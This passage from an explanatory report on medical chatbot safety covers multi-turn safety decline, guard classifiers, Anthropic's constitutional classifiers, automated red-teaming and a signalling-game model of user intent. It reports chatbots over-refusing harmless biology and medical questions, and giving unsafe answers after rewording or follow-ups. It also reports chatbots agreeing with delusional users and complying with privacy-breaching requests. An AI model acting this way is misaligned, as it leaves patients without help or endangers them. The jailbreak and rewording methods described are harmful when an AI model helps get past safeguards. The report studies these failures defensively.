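For Grok and Llama, repetition at the initial unsafe rate would be enough to explain the result. The other six models failed more often than repetition alone would predict, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed far more often. Across all models, the unsafe rate rose from 26.4% on the first answer to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. If failures at those rates had been independent, 87% of conversations would have contained at least one unsafe answer. The actual figure was 71.6%, so the failures clustered in certain conversations.

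A safe first answer was therefore weak evidence that later answers would be safe. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with one, 61.4% later included an unsafe answer. After a safe first answer, the share of unsafe second answers ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on the kind of follow-up request.

A language model labeled all the answers, and the physicians checked a sample of 400 conversations. They found at least one unsafe answer in 70.5% of these, compared with the model's 66.0%, so the automated labels may slightly understate the problem. As in MultiTurnPSB, the tested models ran without an operator's instructions.

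*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark that uses automatically generated attacks, found a similar decline. The median safety score fell from about 9.5 for the first answer to 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third, and specialized medical models fell below 4. As in the other two tests, most of the drop came with the first follow-up.

Pressure may not cause all of this decline. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real exchanges between patients and physicians, with no attacker, and compared the chatbots' answers with the physicians'. By the third answer, GPT-5 had lost 11% of its initial performance and Claude Haiku 27.5%. The benchmark measures answer quality, not refusals, but a model that loses track of a patient's story may also lose track of why it refused an earlier request.

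Long conversations can also go wrong without any request that a safeguard would refuse. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis. A language model played the users and tried to draw out harmful responses over up to ten turns, but it was instructed not to ask directly for steps toward self-harm, violence or crime. The chatbots' concerning behavior increased as the conversations went on. It often consisted of responses that would normally be supportive, such as agreeing with the user, when the user's beliefs were part of the illness.

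In the same study, the first seriously concerning reply became much safer when the user's message just before it was replaced with a calmer one, so the chatbots were reacting to the user's latest message, not only to the length of the conversation. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Language models produced the ratings, which agreed only moderately with those of individual clinicians (a correlation of 0.49), though slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.41).

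### How much the search matters in practice

None of these experiments measures how many real patients reword a question after a refusal. The University of Oxford, where some of the mental health researchers work, warns that the study's adversarial tests don't show how often concerning conversations occur in ordinary use. If most people ask once and accept the answer, a fixed test set describes their risk fairly well. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe answer to 5% of harmful requests, and one user in ten tries four times. By the retry formula, 18.5% of the persistent users get an unsafe answer, but the share among all users rises only from 5% to about 6.4%. The persistent users are likely to include the most desperate or malicious people, so the overall share can hide the cases that matter most.

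In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a rejected person tries again only if the gain outweighs the effort, so even a safeguard that is easy to get around will stop those who care little about the answer. But honest patients also have to make that effort. Someone who is ill, frightened or writing in a second language may find it harder to reword a question than a determined attacker does, and may give up sooner.

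Another objection is that much of the information is available elsewhere. If a package leaflet states the maximum dose, a chatbot that refuses to repeat it prevents little harm, and a user who gets around the refusal gains little. This is a good argument against guarding general facts, but a weaker one against guarding advice that applies those facts to a particular person, such as the schedule for stopping seizure medicine that ChatGPT allegedly drew up for Bowen Wan. Jamil and Schmitt draw the same distinction, and count medication information as unsafe only when it helps the user carry out the stated plan.

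A chatbot's developer also cannot assume that a later barrier will stop someone from acting on bad advice. Prescription requirements should provide that barrier for many drugs, but Jamil and Schmitt cite a review of 162 studies from 52 countries which estimated that pharmacies supplied antibiotics without a prescription in 63.4% of the encounters assessed.

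## Classifiers that read meaning, and how they are kept current

The usual proposal for dealing with users who reword their requests is to replace static safeguards with adaptive ones, but people use "adaptive" in three senses:

- The safeguard responds to what a message means in its context.
- It responds to the course of a conversation, so earlier messages affect how it treats the next one.
- Its developers revise it when they find failures.

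A safeguard can have any of these properties without the others. A trained classifier that nobody updates responds to meaning but keeps making the same mistakes. A clinic that adds "Coumadin" to its word list after a missed warning has revised its filter, but the filter still matches only words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grew more cautious during the conversations in MultiTurnPSB, although nobody retrained it between messages.

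### How a guard classifier works

Developers train a guard classifier on examples that people or language models have labeled safe or unsafe, so that it gives unsafe examples high scores and safe ones low scores. Most guard classifiers start from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, so they can recognize that a question about Advil and Coumadin resembles one about ibuprofen and warfarin, even if the labeled examples included only the generic names.

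Let s(m) be the score of message m, from 0 to 1, and let t be a threshold that the developer chooses. The classifier flags m if s(m) ≥ t.

The same kind of classifier can examine the question, the drafted answer or both together. A classifier that examines only answers can't judge a reply such as "Yes, that amount is fine", because whether that reply is safe depends on the question.

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, made this approach widely known. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained to sort users' messages and chatbots' answers into categories of risk. Operators can write their own categories, so a clinic could add a medical risk without training a new model, but there is no guarantee that the model will interpret the new category correctly.

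A language-model judge needs no special training. The operator gives a general-purpose LLM written instructions and a message, and asks for a verdict. Reddy and Reddy's study used judges of this type. A judge often returns only "safe" or "unsafe", but an operator can run it several times on the same message and use the number of "unsafe" verdicts as a rough score.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier scores 100 harmful and 1,000 legitimate messages. With invented numbers, three thresholds might give these results:

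| Threshold | Harmful messages missed, of 100 | Legitimate messages flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 3 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. As long as some legitimate messages score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Reducing both at once requires a better classifier.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They ran a language-model judge four times on each conversation to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's own guard classifier had missed.

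For 10,000 conversations from September 2025, the psychologists reviewed every conversation flagged in at least one of four runs. They had to read 276 conversations, and only 45 (16%) contained real signs of risk. This was more work than they could sustain, so for 10,000 conversations from December the team required three flags. The psychologists then had 68 conversations to read, of which 35 (51%) contained signs of risk.

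The higher threshold seems to have done little harm. Among the 318 September conversations that received only one or two flags, the audit found no case where a person at risk went without crisis resources. But the two batches came from different months, so the threshold may not explain all of the improvement.

### Tests on medical messages

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* tested four guard classifiers on its 1,100 high-risk queries and on 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam. The table's last column shows what their precision would be if one message in 1,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example.

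| Guard classifier | Harmful queries blocked | Harmless questions blocked | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 1,085 (98.6%) | 74 (7.4%) | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 1,063 (96.6%) | 38 (3.8%) | 2.5% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 1,044 (94.9%) | 53 (5.3%) | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 506 (46.0%) | 2 (0.2%) | 19% |

The percentages for harmful queries are calculated from the paper's counts, because the rates it prints for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma are higher than those counts imply. The paper also gives different false-alarm rates elsewhere, including the 0.1% used in the earlier example.

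The three small open models catch far more harmful prompts than the keyword filter in Reddy and Reddy's study did, though they were tested on different prompts. At a realistic base rate of harmful messages, however, around 98% of the messages they block would be legitimate. OpenAI's tool rarely blocks a harmless question but misses more than half of the harmful ones. None of the four would work well as the only safeguard in a clinic.

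The false-alarm rates also depend on which harmless questions are tested. Exam questions are written in textbook language and may not resemble what a frightened parent would type. Sheoran and Hao's classifiers had much higher false-alarm rates on harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* also measures the effect of blocking on a model that already rarely gives unsafe answers. With Llama Guard 3 in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The classifier prevented about 16 unsafe answers and replaced more than a thousand good responses with a stock refusal.

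An average miss rate can also hide the most serious misses. *MHDash* (2026) tested eight models on mental health dialogues and reported misses separately for each level of risk. Two of the models, built on the older language models BERT and RoBERTa, missed every severe case. Each of the eight models missed between 44% and 78% of moderate cases.

Few published results show how much earlier messages help a classifier. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a classifier that uses all previous turns to sort a message as safe, self-harm or harm to others. The classifier missed 12% of risky messages on each of two public test sets, with false-alarm rates of 2% and 6%. But both sets contain only single messages, so these figures can't show whether the history helps.

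A case from the Ash audit suggests that it can. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colors for thoughts of self-harm, and later used only the code. Ash's guard classifier didn't flag the coded messages. The chatbot's language model, which had the explanation in its context, recognized them and offered crisis resources.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the classifiers that guard its Claude models. These classifiers target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results may not apply to questions about medicines. The figures do show what a well-funded safeguard costs.

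The classifiers take their name from a "constitution", written rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic uses language models to generate training examples from these rules, so it can change the classifiers by rewriting the rules, generating new examples and retraining. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

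*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes to the first version of the classifiers. That version checked questions and answers separately, and testers found ways to make each look harmless, so the team built an exchange classifier that examines the answer together with the question while the model is still writing.

This was more expensive to run, so they added a cheaper classifier that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the stronger one. As with the telehealth company's word list, a false alarm at the first stage doesn't block anyone.

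Finally, they replaced the first stage with a linear probe. While an LLM writes, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. During training, the team averaged the sum over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm. In the finished system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

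Paid testers tried to get past each version. In the table, an attack counts as a serious failure if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
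| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing cost is the clearest result. Anthropic also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the older design's figure as published in 2025. When the team reran that design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third.

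The evidence for greater resistance to attack is weaker than the table suggests. One failure in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28 per million, which is higher than the 19 per million found for the first version. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between versions.

### Finding failures and retraining

A guard classifier stays current only if someone keeps looking for its mistakes. Testers search for messages it gets wrong, and developers add these to the training data with the correct labels and retrain it. The testers then search again with new attempts, because the classifier may have learned to handle the old ones without improving on anything else. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attempts, all by people whose work had never entered the training data.

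Classifiers can raise false alarms as well as miss harmful queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent instead to Opus 5, a less capable model. This makes it more likely that a classifier caused the refusals Okonkwo and colleagues recorded on rare diseases.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier diverted biology queries about 85% less often. Anthropic expects most of the benefit to go to everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

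Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content, but it doesn't give a miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from telling harmless and dangerous questions apart more accurately and how much comes from a more permissive boundary.

### Automated testing of medical models

Searching by hand for failures in medical answers is slow. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) automated the search. They tested 15 models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's medical model MedGemma. They included a sixteenth, o3-mini, only in the robustness test.

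That test began with MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions on which the models had a median score of 86%. For each model, the team took 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. An attacking program, run by o3, then had up to five rounds to change each question so that the model would get it wrong. It had six tools, which could, for example, insert irrelevant details, add plausible wrong options or ask which treatments were *not* appropriate. After each round, it chose its next change based on the model's answers.

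About 94% of the correct answers became wrong. Even the most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions. The team then made a single change to each of 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians. On average, the six best models violated a previously met criterion in 76% of these cases.

Three further tests also found high failure rates:

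| Test | Failure counted | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, 81 requests | The model complied with a request that would breach privacy law | 86% |
| The same requests, with an instruction to obey privacy law | The same | 67% |
| Bias, 415 scenarios | One added sentence, such as an appeal to authority, changed the recommendation | 81% |
| False claims, 131 prompts | The answer contained a factual or reasoning error | 74% |

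These numbers depend partly on how the tests were designed. The team chose the prompts in the last row because they had reliably caused errors in older models. In the MedQA test, one wrong answer in five rounds counted as a failure, so a failure rate of 43% per round would be enough to produce 94% by the retry formula. The test also included only questions that a model had answered correctly, so any change in correctness counted against it.

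Several of the tools used to alter the questions also changed the correct answer, so a model's failure on the new version isn't necessarily brittleness. A model that can name the best treatment but fails to list all the wrong ones has a different weakness. Two physicians checked samples of altered questions from the three tools most likely to produce faulty ones and found 86% to 97% valid, so faulty questions explain only a small part of the result.

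Pan and colleagues use these results to argue that static benchmarks go out of date because new models soon reach the top scores and developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not. As evidence, they note that model rankings differed sharply between MedQA and HealthBench. That is suggestive, but exam questions and open-ended advice require different skills, so the rankings might differ even if nobody had trained on the tests.

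Stamatis and colleagues provide more direct evidence for part of this argument. Ash and all the general models they compared it with scored close to 100% on two published safety tests. On a third, the general models gave potentially harmful answers to 18% to 52% of prompts, while Ash did so for 6.2%. The first two tests could no longer distinguish between these models, even though they still differed in safety.

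Automated testing can also go out of date. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train their models to resist these particular tools, and they invite others to add new ones. They also propose using the failures as training data but didn't test whether this makes models safer. Their study examined models' answers, not guard classifiers, so it is stronger evidence for continual testing than for any particular repair.

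### What a perfect score proves

Reddy and Reddy's judges caught all 50 malicious prompts, but this result can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. If a judge's true miss rate is q and the prompts are independent, its chance of catching all n prompts is (1 − q)^n. For n = 50 and q = 5.8%, this is 5%. The rule of three approximates the upper bound on the miss rate as 3/n.

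| Harmful prompts, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Reddy and Reddy's machine-written prompts may resemble one another more than patients' messages do, and fifty similar prompts provide less information than fifty varied ones. The bound doesn't cover users who send strategic inputs, because they look for messages unlike those the developers tested.

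Which conversations go into n also matters. In the Ash audit, psychologists who didn't know the automated verdicts read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues divide 3 by 600 and conclude that at most 0.5% of conversations involve a missed crisis. But only 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so a failure in 0.5% of all conversations would mean failing half of the people at risk. The six relevant cases alone can't rule out a miss rate as high as 39%.

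The larger audit makes a rate that high seem unlikely. Among the 20,000 conversations, psychologists confirmed 80 with signs of risk that Ash's guard classifier had missed, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. But the audit counted only cases that the language-model judge had flagged, so it would have left out any that both the classifier and the judge missed.

### Why layers help

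Testers who adapt to a learned safeguard can still defeat it, as experts with automated tools did with Anthropic's two-stage system. Defenders usually reply that several layers make this harder. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. In practice, similar safeguards tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. This helps explain why adding the probe improved protection more than adding another classifier did.

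Testers found four attacks that worked on all eight forbidden questions against the first version of Anthropic's system, after an average of 27 hours each. Against the exchange classifier they found one, which took 100 hours. These times probably overstate the protection a similar system would give a medical chatbot, because a person who wants a single piece of medical information needs to succeed only once.

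A provider can also charge for blocked requests. As of September 2026, Anthropic bills for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model writes anything. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic says that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates, but users also pay when the classifier blocks a harmless question.

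## Estimating the user's intent: the signalling-game proposal

A guard classifier sorts messages by what users request, but the right response to some requests, such as a question about how much of a drug is toxic, also depends on who is asking.

Under one proposal, the chatbot estimates how likely the user is to be malicious, then weighs the benefit of answering against the possible damage. The idea comes from signalling games in economics, in which an informed sender picks a message and an uninformed receiver infers the sender's type and acts. The theory gives a simple rule for when to answer. The rule depends on the probability that the user is malicious, and the theory also explains why that is so hard to estimate.

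### Senders, receivers and beliefs

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes a game with three steps. First, the sender learns their own type, which the receiver can't see. The sender then chooses a message, and finally the receiver reads it and chooses an action. What each side gains can depend on the type, the message and the action. Here the sender is the user, whose type is honest or malicious, and the message is their question and any explanation they give with it. The receiver is the chatbot, which can answer or refuse.

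The receiver starts with a belief about how common each type is and updates it with Bayes' rule. Let b be the share of users who are malicious, a the probability that a malicious user sends a particular message, and h the probability that an honest user sends it. After receiving the message, the chatbot should believe that the user is malicious with probability

p = (b × a) / (b × a + (1 − b) × h).

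This is the formula for precision again, with a message in place of an alarm. If both types of user are equally likely to send the message, then a = h and p = b, so the message gives no information about the user's type.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the toxic amount of a drug. Of these, 900 are nurses with a good reason to ask, and the other 100 are malicious and not nurses. All the nurses mention their job. What the chatbot can infer from that claim depends on how many of the malicious users also say they are nurses.

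| Who claims to be a nurse | Malicious users among those who do | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users only | 0 of 900 | Separating |
| Honest users and half of the malicious ones | 50 of 950 (5.3%) | Partially revealing |
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | Pooling |

The receiver can tell honest and malicious users apart in a separating outcome, where they send different messages, but not in a pooling outcome, where they send the same ones.

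Game theorists predict the outcome by looking for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Suppose the chatbot answers anyone who claims to be a nurse and refuses everyone else. Any malicious user who hasn't made the claim would then do better by making it, so the outcomes in the first two rows can't be equilibria and only pooling remains possible.

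### Why a claim to be a nurse proves little

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a signal can distinguish between types. In his example, an employer can't see how productive an applicant is. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education doesn't change these values, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2.

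Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will skip education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. At y* = 1.5, education would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive worker with 1.25, compared with 1 for either without it.

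The signal works because the people the employer wants to screen out find it harder to send. If both groups found it equally hard, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

Typing "I'm a nurse" takes everyone the same few seconds, but a parent who has found an open medicine bottle may be unwilling to lie about their job, while a malicious user probably would. A chatbot that answers only users who claim to be nurses would then refuse the parent and answer the malicious user. Sobel gives a doctor's framed diploma as an example of a more informative signal, since a doctor who misrepresents her credentials faces large penalties.

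Anthropic's charge for blocked biology requests is closer to what Spence's argument requires, because it applies to people whose requests the classifier flags as dangerous. But it separates users only as well as the classifier does.

A costly signal can also leave everyone worse off. If half of Spence's workers belong to each group and nobody gets an education, the employer pays everyone the average of 1.5. With the education rule at y* = 1.5, the two groups net 1 and 1.25. Similarly, honest patients could lose more by having to prove their intent than they gain when the chatbot treats them as honest.

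Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself affect the sender's payoff. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that a cheap-talk game always has an equilibrium in which messages carry no information. Every equilibrium is like this when, for example, the receiver has only two possible actions and all types of sender prefer the same one. A chatbot that can only answer or refuse is such a receiver, because honest and malicious users both want an answer. If one wording were more likely to get an answer, all of them would use it.

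That result assumes that users know which wording works and can use it freely. Many malicious users won't make the effort, so in practice the wording of a request can still give some evidence of intent. The strength of that evidence depends on how many users adjust to the safeguard.

Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender whose preferences differ somewhat from the receiver's. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and under some further assumptions the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

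The following numerical example is based on Wolitzky's. Suppose a patient knows how serious their condition is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The chatbot wants to recommend a level of care equal to the severity, and the patient wants 0.1 more than that. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the recommendation and what it wants. The patient can't credibly report an exact value, because the chatbot would expect exaggeration. The most the chatbot can learn is whether the severity is above or below 0.3. It then recommends the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A patient at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from both recommendations, and so is indifferent between them. Patients below 0.3 prefer the lower recommendation and patients above it prefer the higher one, so everyone has a reason to report the correct range. If the patient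 wanted care 0.25 or more above the severity, the chatbot would learn nothing from the messages.

A chatbot has some reason to believe what patients tell it about their symptoms, because a patient who lies gets advice for the wrong illness. A malicious user can lie about their purpose without that drawback. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate line of theory, begun in 1981, in which people can withhold information but not lie. A chatbot that verified its users' identities would be closer to that case, because users couldn't fake who they are.

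### A rule for answering, asking or refusing

*Balancing Safety and Information Disclosure in Medical Chatbots* (Bimaj, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, applies the signalling game to a chatbot that retrieves passages from clinical documents and uses GPT-4 to write its answers. The chatbot estimates the probability p that the user is an attacker, then allows the request, restricts it by refusing and referring the user to a medical professional, or asks the user to clarify. If it asks, it scores the next message in the same way, and by the third message it has to answer or refuse.

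The rule depends on two quantities. The benefit of serving an honest user is r, and the damage from serving an attacker is k. The chatbot's payoffs for the two final actions are:

| User | Allow | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with probability 1 − p | r | −r |
| Attacker, with probability p | −k | k |

The expected payoff of each action is the average of its two payoffs, weighted by their probabilities:

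- Allow: (1 − p)r − pk
- Restrict: pk − (1 − p)r

Allowing is at least as good as restricting if (1 − p)r ≥ pk. Adding pr to both sides gives r ≥ p(r + k), so the chatbot should allow the request if

p ≤ r / (r + k).

The threshold would be the same if a refusal counted as zero for both kinds of user, so it doesn't depend on treating a blocked attacker as a gain.

When the damage equals the benefit, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% when the damage is nine times the benefit, and to 1% when it is 99 times the benefit. For the most serious requests, the chatbot would therefore have to distinguish a user who is 0.5% likely to be an attacker from one who is 2% likely, which few methods of estimating intent could do reliably.

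Under pooling, attackers write exactly as honest users do, so p is the same for every user and equals the share of attackers. If 1% of users are attackers, then under the rule the chatbot should answer everyone when k is less than 99 times r and refuse everyone when k is greater.

Computer security researchers had already used payoffs like these. Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, model a network operator who must permit or restrict a user's request for greater access without knowing whether the user is legitimate. In their game, an attacker loses something when the operator restricts the request and can avoid the loss by not asking. In Bimaj's game, a refused attacker loses nothing. That seems realistic for a chatbot, but it means that trying is always worthwhile, so the threat of refusal does not deter attackers.

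### Checking the thresholds

Clarification makes the calculation harder. Bimaj assigns it a cost c and multiplies its payoffs by 0.7 for the first question and 0.2 for the second, because a second question adds less. The thesis calls these "heuristic values used to illustrate the model". The formulas in the implemented version are:

- First question: 0.7(1 − p)k + 0.7pr − c
- Second question: 0.2(1 − p)k + 0.2pr − c

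With the chosen values of r = 2, k = 1 and c = 0.05, the four expected payoffs become:

- Allow: 2 − 3p
- Restrict: 3p − 2
- First question: 0.65 + 0.7p
- Second question: 0.15 + 0.2p

Bimaj sets the lower threshold where allowing and asking the first question are equally good. Setting 2 − 3p equal to 0.65 + 0.7p gives p = 1.35/3.7, or about 0.365. The upper threshold is where asking the second question and restricting are equally good. Setting 0.15 + 0.2p equal to 3p − 2 gives p = 2.15/2.8, or about 0.768. The thesis reports 0.39 and 0.79, apparently because those values are approximate readings from a graph.

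A bigger problem is that the upper threshold compares restricting with the second question, although the first question has a higher payoff at every p. Setting 0.65 + 0.7p equal to 3p − 2 gives p = 1.15, but a probability can't exceed 1, so restricting never beats the first question. Even when the chatbot is certain that the user is an attacker, the first question has a payoff of 1.35 and restricting has a payoff of 1.

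The cause is a swap in the formulas. They multiply the probability of an honest user, 1 − p, by the damage k, and the probability of an attacker, p, by the benefit r. Elsewhere the thesis pairs honest users with r and attackers with k. With that pairing, the first question is worth

0.7(1 − p)r + 0.7pk − c = 1.35 − 0.7p.

Allowing is now best when p is below 0.65/2.3, or about 0.28, and restricting is best when p is above 3.35/3.7, or about 0.91. Between these values, the chatbot should ask a question. After the first question, a second is worth asking only if p is between about 0.59 and 0.73.

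The swap looks like a slip, because an earlier section of the thesis uses the right pairing to calculate the range of p in which the chatbot should ask for clarification. For a question with a multiplier of 0.9 and no cost, that range is r/(19k + r) to 19r/(k + 19r), or about 0.10 to 0.97 at the values used here. But the swapped formulas appear again in the results chapter, and the chatbot uses the thresholds that Bimaj derived from them.

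The slip would matter more if attacks were more damaging. If k were 3 instead of 1, the swapped formula would give a value of 2.05 for questioning a user who is certainly honest and 2 for answering directly. The chatbot would then question everybody before answering.

The corrected version still overstates the value of clarification. In the earlier section, a multiplier of 0.9 means a 10% chance of error, but the payoff of 0.9k counts each error as zero rather than as a loss. An attacker who gives a convincing reply gets the answer and does damage k, and an honest user who replies badly gets a refusal. If 0.7 means that the question identifies the user correctly 70% of the time, and the other 30% count as losses, the multiplier falls to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The first question is then worth 0.75 − 0.4p, and the chatbot should ask it only when p is between about 0.48 and 0.81.

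The choice of r = 2 and k = 1 matters at least as much. With these values, the benefit of helping one honest user is twice the damage of a successful attack. Bimaj calls this scenario realistic, and it may be for general health facts, but not for an answer that could contribute to someone's death. With k = 20 and the corrected pairing, the chatbot should answer without asking first only if p is below 0.02.

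| Version of the model | Answer if p is below | Refuse if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| As reported in the thesis | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Thesis formulas, refusal compared with the second question | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Thesis formulas, best action at each p | 0.36 | Never |
| Corrected pairing | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Corrected pairing, errors counted as losses | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Corrected pairing, k = 20 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

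The thesis is also inconsistent about the last step of the conversation. When the chatbot can no longer ask, the threshold should be r/(r + k), or about 0.67. The thesis gives 0.65, again from the graph, but in its sample conversation the chatbot answers on the third attempt only if p is below 0.39. A user whose final score is 0.5 would get an answer with the 0.65 threshold but a refusal with 0.39.

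None of these errors affects the basic rule. They do mean that nobody should copy 0.39 and 0.79 into a working chatbot.

### Where the estimate of intent comes from

The rule takes p as given, so the chatbot needs a way to estimate it. Bimaj took patients' questions from a public collection of medical questions and answers. These contained very few adversarial prompts, so Bimaj added adversarial-looking medical prompts from a public Anthropic dataset. ChatGPT then scored 2,000 of the messages from 0 (honest) to 1 (attacker).

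A later passage in the thesis contradicts this account, stating that ChatGPT generated the 2,000 messages, a program created another 8,000, and the scores were assigned by hand. On either account, the scores are opinions about how a message reads, given without knowing what its writer intended.

Bimaj divided the scores into three categories (honest, clarify and attacker) and trained a classifier on 1,600 of the messages to predict the category. The classifier gives each word in a message a weight that rises with how often the message uses it and falls with how common it is in the whole collection. It then uses these weights to calculate a probability for each category. The results on the other 400 messages were:

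| Category | Messages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 83 | 0.566 | 0.922 |
| Clarify | 203 | 0.936 | 0.805 |
| Honest | 114 | 0.904 | 0.912 |

These figures imply that the classifier labeled 51 messages as attacks, 47 of them correctly, and missed 36 of the 83 attack messages. They also imply that it wrongly labeled only 10 messages as honest, so at least 26 of the missed attacks must have gone to the clarify category, where the chatbot would question the user before answering.

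The precision of 92% depends on a test set in which 21% of the messages were attacks. Among the other 317 messages, the false-alarm rate was 4/317, or about 1.3%. If 1% of a clinic's users are attackers, then

precision = (0.01 × 0.566) / (0.01 × 0.566 + 0.99 × 0.0126) ≈ 0.31.

Out of 10,000 users, the classifier would flag 57 of the 100 attackers and about 125 honest people. The false-alarm rate is estimated from only four false alarms, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.2%, and precision anywhere from roughly 15% to 60%.

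Under the corrected model, the chatbot should ask a question when a flagged user is 31% likely to be an attacker, even with k = 20. The implemented chatbot instead treats the score as the probability that the user is an attacker, and refuses at 0.79 or above. It doesn't use Bayes' rule, which appears in the theory chapters, to adjust the score for how rare attackers are.

The chatbot could also ask questions very often. When Bimaj applied the classifier to the full dataset, it labelled 5,311 messages "clarify", 2,863 "honest" and 1,897 "attacker", so only 28% would have received an immediate answer. The thesis doesn't give the number of messages from each source, so we can't tell how many ordinary patients would have been questioned or refused. If most messages came from patients, the chatbot would be tiresome to use.

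The most basic weakness is that the classifier estimates intent from words. It is more flexible than a keyword filter because it weighs many words instead of matching one. But a user can still change the score by rewording a message, and two people with different intentions get the same score if they send the same message. The classifier's recall of 57% is close to the 52% of Reddy and Reddy's keyword filter, although the two tests used different prompts and can't be compared directly.

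Research on computer security suggests a better source of evidence. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) adds a detector to the signalling game. The detector is more likely to raise an alarm when the sender is deceptive than when the sender is honest, and neither player can change these probabilities. The alarm therefore stays informative even if deceptive senders choose their messages carefully.

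Bimaj's classifier has no such protection. In the test, it was about 45 times as likely to flag a message from the attacker category as any other message. If attackers learned to avoid the words it associates with attacks, that ratio could fall toward 1. At 1, a flag would not help the chatbot tell attackers from other users. The chatbot would be back in the pooling outcome, and its estimate of p would be useless even though its rule still looked precise.

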